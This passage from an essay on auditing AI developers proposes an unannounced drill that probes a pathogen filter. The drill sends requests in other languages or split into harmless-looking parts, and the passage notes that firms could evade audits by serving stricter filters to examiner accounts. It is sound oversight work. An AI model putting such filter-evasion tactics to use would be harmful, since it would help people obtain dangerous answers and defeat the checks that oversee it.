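| The same faults recurring | Test material leaked at Y-12 in both 2003 and 2012 | The repair is slow, or people are searching harder | Dated records of the repair, and a retest on a new case |
| No release ever delayed | No direct case; the closest is OpenAI letting a test continue after an alert in June 2026 | Problems come to light early enough to fix on schedule | Requests for a delay, who refused them and what happened next |
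| Owners without authority | Federal officials at Y-12 could not make the contractor carry out repairs | The owner gets results by persuasion | What happened the last time the owner objected |
| Drill results unrelated to incident response | Y-12 had high ratings before the 2012 intrusion | The drill covered a different task, or one incident was bad luck | Drill results compared with the response to many real alerts of the same type |

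A rise in activity before an inspection is especially easy to misread. Devkaran and O'Farrell (2015), in *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures*, followed 27 quality measures at a hospital in Abu Dhabi for four years. In the year before an accreditation inspection, 20 measures improved significantly. After the inspection, the trend worsened for 13 of them, and some measures dropped immediately. An observer at that point might have concluded that the hospital had improved only for the inspection.

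But three years later, performance was still about 90 percent, roughly 20 percentage points above where it started. A slower trend can mean that a measure has little room left to rise, as when staff already complete a form for 97 percent of patients. The study had no comparison hospital, so something other than the inspection may have caused the lasting gain. Still, an examiner who sees a burst of activity at an AI developer should look again several months later before calling it ceremonial.

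Recurring faults also take time to interpret. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (McDonough, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the State Comptroller found New York City had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 on its own use of AI. Three years is long enough to raise doubts, but the city had made some progress. An examiner would want to know whether each remaining fault has someone responsible for it, a budget and a deadline, and whether the deadline has already been postponed several times.

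If a company has released few models, the absence of delays is weak evidence of ceremonial compliance. Suppose a serious review would delay one release in five. A company with such a review would have a 26 percent chance of making six releases without a delay (0.8⁶), but only a 7 percent chance of making twelve. The one-in-five rate is invented, and a careful company may delay fewer releases because its engineers test safeguards earlier. The examiner should therefore look for requests to delay a release. If the person responsible for the pathogen filter has asked for a delay four times and managers have refused every time, the record of punctual releases looks much worse.

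An examiner who checks for all seven signs will often find at least one by chance, even at a well-run company. If each sign had a 15 percent chance of appearing at such a company, independently of the others, at least one would appear 68 percent of the time (1 − 0.85⁷). A sign should count heavily only after someone has collected the further evidence and the innocent explanation has failed.

### How much a pass should change an outsider's opinion

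The value of a passed drill depends on how many badly controlled firms would also have passed it. The following figures are invented. Suppose half of all firms control their risks well and the other half comply only ceremonially. In an announced drill, 95 percent of the well-controlled firms pass, but so do 80 percent of the ceremonial ones, because they have had time to prepare. The probability that a firm that passes is well controlled is

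(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.54.

An outsider who put the probability of good control at 50 percent should therefore raise it only to 54 percent after a pass. A failure should change the estimate more, lowering it to 20 percent, because only 5 percent of the well-controlled firms fail, compared with 20 percent of the ceremonial ones.

Now suppose the drill is unannounced and an outsider chooses the sample. More of the good firms fail, because some of their files are untidy or the right person is away, and 85 percent pass. Only 25 percent of the ceremonial firms do. A pass now raises the probability of good control to

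(0.5 × 0.85) ÷ (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.77.

A failure lowers it to 17 percent, not much lower than after a failed announced drill, so the better design mainly makes a pass more informative.

Passes in repeated announced drills are unlikely to be independent evidence, because a firm that has learned to prepare for one drill can prepare for the next in the same way. If they were independent, seven passes in a row would also raise the probability that the firm controls its risks well to 77 percent. The result depends on the starting probability too. If only 20 percent of firms controlled their risks well, even a pass in the unannounced drill would raise the probability to only 46 percent.

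Surprise may not make inspections more effective. Denmark's hospital accreditation institute tried unannounced inspections and found them no better than announced ones at detecting problems, according to Scanlan, Flenady and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*. They also say there is little evidence to support short-notice inspections, though Australia has required them of its hospitals since July 2023.

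If the Danish result held for AI developers, pass rates would stay near 95 and 80 percent without advance notice, and a pass would still be very weak evidence of control. An examiner who arrives unannounced but reads the same policies in the same order may learn nothing more. The invented 25 percent therefore also depends on the examiner choosing the sample, comparing the records with events and trying to break the safeguard.

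### A better drill for the pathogen filter

Suppose a developer's risk assessment still relies on the test in which the filter stopped 490 of 500 dangerous requests. A better drill would examine whether that figure is true, whether the filter works on the model now on sale and whether staff respond when it fails. An examiner whom the company did not choose would run it in seven steps:

1. The examiner draws a date and one of the company's past releases at random, and writes down a prediction and a pass mark. Before anyone on the safety team hears of the drill, someone outside the team copies its logs.
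2. On the day, the examiner asks whoever is on duty for the risk assessment of that release and the test records behind it. The examiner notes how long this takes but gives no credit for speed.
3. The examiner compares the records with the computing cluster's job history, which the safety team cannot edit. The number of test rounds should match, and so should the dates and the versions of the model and filter.
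4. The examiner sends 200 new requests to the model through ordinary customer accounts. Half resemble the company's original test requests. The other half use other languages, or split a request into harmless-looking parts.
5. If a request gets through, the examiner reports it to customer support as a user would. The examiner then times how long staff take to recognize the problem, decide what to do and contain it. If nothing gets through, the examiner reports a fictional failure.
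6. The examiner writes a report that gives the cause of each fault, the person responsible for the repair and a deadline.
7. After the deadline, a different examiner repeats the live test without notice, using new requests.

The two halves of the live test can reveal different problems. If the filter stops 98 percent of requests like the original ones, about two of the first hundred should get through, and seven or more would get through by chance less than once in 200 drills. A result that bad would mean that the company's figure was wrong or that the filter had weakened since the test, and the company would have to find out what happened. If the first hundred go as expected but 30 of the second hundred get through, the report was accurate but the original test was too narrow, and the company needs a broader test and a stronger filter.

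The live test can show that a filter is weak much more easily than it can prove that it is strong, because even a perfect result leaves room for doubt. If 3 percent of the new kinds of request could defeat the filter, it would still block all hundred about 5 percent of the time. An attacker who made 50 independent attempts with these new kinds of request would have a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

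Medicine offers a model for the live test. Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020, *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*) sent trained people posing as patients to primary care practices in New Jersey. They measured the quality of care and whether the doctors' notes matched the visit, then gave the practices feedback. The visitors in a study by Zabar, Hanley and colleagues (2014, *Unannounced standardized patients*) also rated the medical assistants and how easy the clinic was to navigate. An examiner with a customer account could similarly test the filter, the support desk and the on-call engineers in one exercise.

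Each part of this drill has a precedent in an older industry or in AI, but nobody has published a trial of the whole drill at an AI developer. Its real pass rates are therefore unknown and could be far from the invented 85 and 25 percent.

### Objections to a more demanding drill

The drill would cost more than timing a search for documents. A company could limit the full version to the few safeguards whose failure would do the most harm, and compare records with the job history more often, since that takes little work. Unannounced drills may also save some money. Scanlan and colleagues describe the heavy cost of preparing for scheduled hospital inspections, which supporters of short-notice visits hope to reduce, though the saving is unproven. A small developer might still struggle to pay for skilled attackers, which is an argument for a common fund.

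A second check can also take little work. The Comptroller's staff found what the city had missed using only documents that the 32 companies had already published. Checking a pathogen filter takes rarer skills, but an examiner could start by rereading a sample of the answers that the company's own testers had marked as safe.

Confidentiality is a more serious problem, because a detailed report on how to defeat the filter would help anyone trying to make a pathogen. The examiner could publish the figures and keep the wording of the successful requests secret. Any dangerous answers would need secure storage, and the examiner could end each exchange once the filter had clearly failed. Test accounts also avoid exposing real customers' conversations. But secrecy protects the company's reputation as well as the public, so the examiner should make the final decision on what to withhold and say publicly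 that something has been withheld.

A drill can also disrupt real work if staff think the simulated failure is real and withdraw a model that thousands of businesses depend on. At least one senior person should know about the drill and be ready to stop it before customers lose service. This makes the last stage less realistic, so the company would have to test its ability to withdraw a model separately, perhaps on a copy that no customer uses.

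Employees may resent being tested in secret. After Berdahl's team told the emergency doctors the true purpose of the study, three of the 12 withdrew their data over privacy concerns. In the New Jersey study, 59 of 64 clinicians volunteered. The studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but a developer would be wise to tell staff that it will run unannounced tests during the year, and to use the results to repair systems before it considers punishing anyone.

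The hardest objection is that companies will learn to game the new signs. Hospitals have long gamed the old ones, and Scanlan and colleagues list tactics such as putting the most compliant staff on duty, befriending the inspectors and arranging the timetable to keep them away from weak areas. An AI developer that knew the seven signs could delay a release by two days for show, vary its drill times or publish a trivial failure every year.

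A regulator should not turn these signs into a score, because companies could then stage them. A company could earn points for a two-day delay even if its engineers changed nothing in that time. Examiners should base their conclusions on evidence that is hard to stage, such as logs the company cannot edit and tests using attacks it has not seen.

A company could cheat even on the live test by identifying the examiner's accounts and giving them a stricter filter than other customers get. Examiners can make this harder by opening accounts through the usual channels, months ahead and under different names, and by checking afterwards which version of the filter handled their requests. A company that cannot tell which accounts belong to examiners could prepare for the test only by strengthening the filter for every customer.
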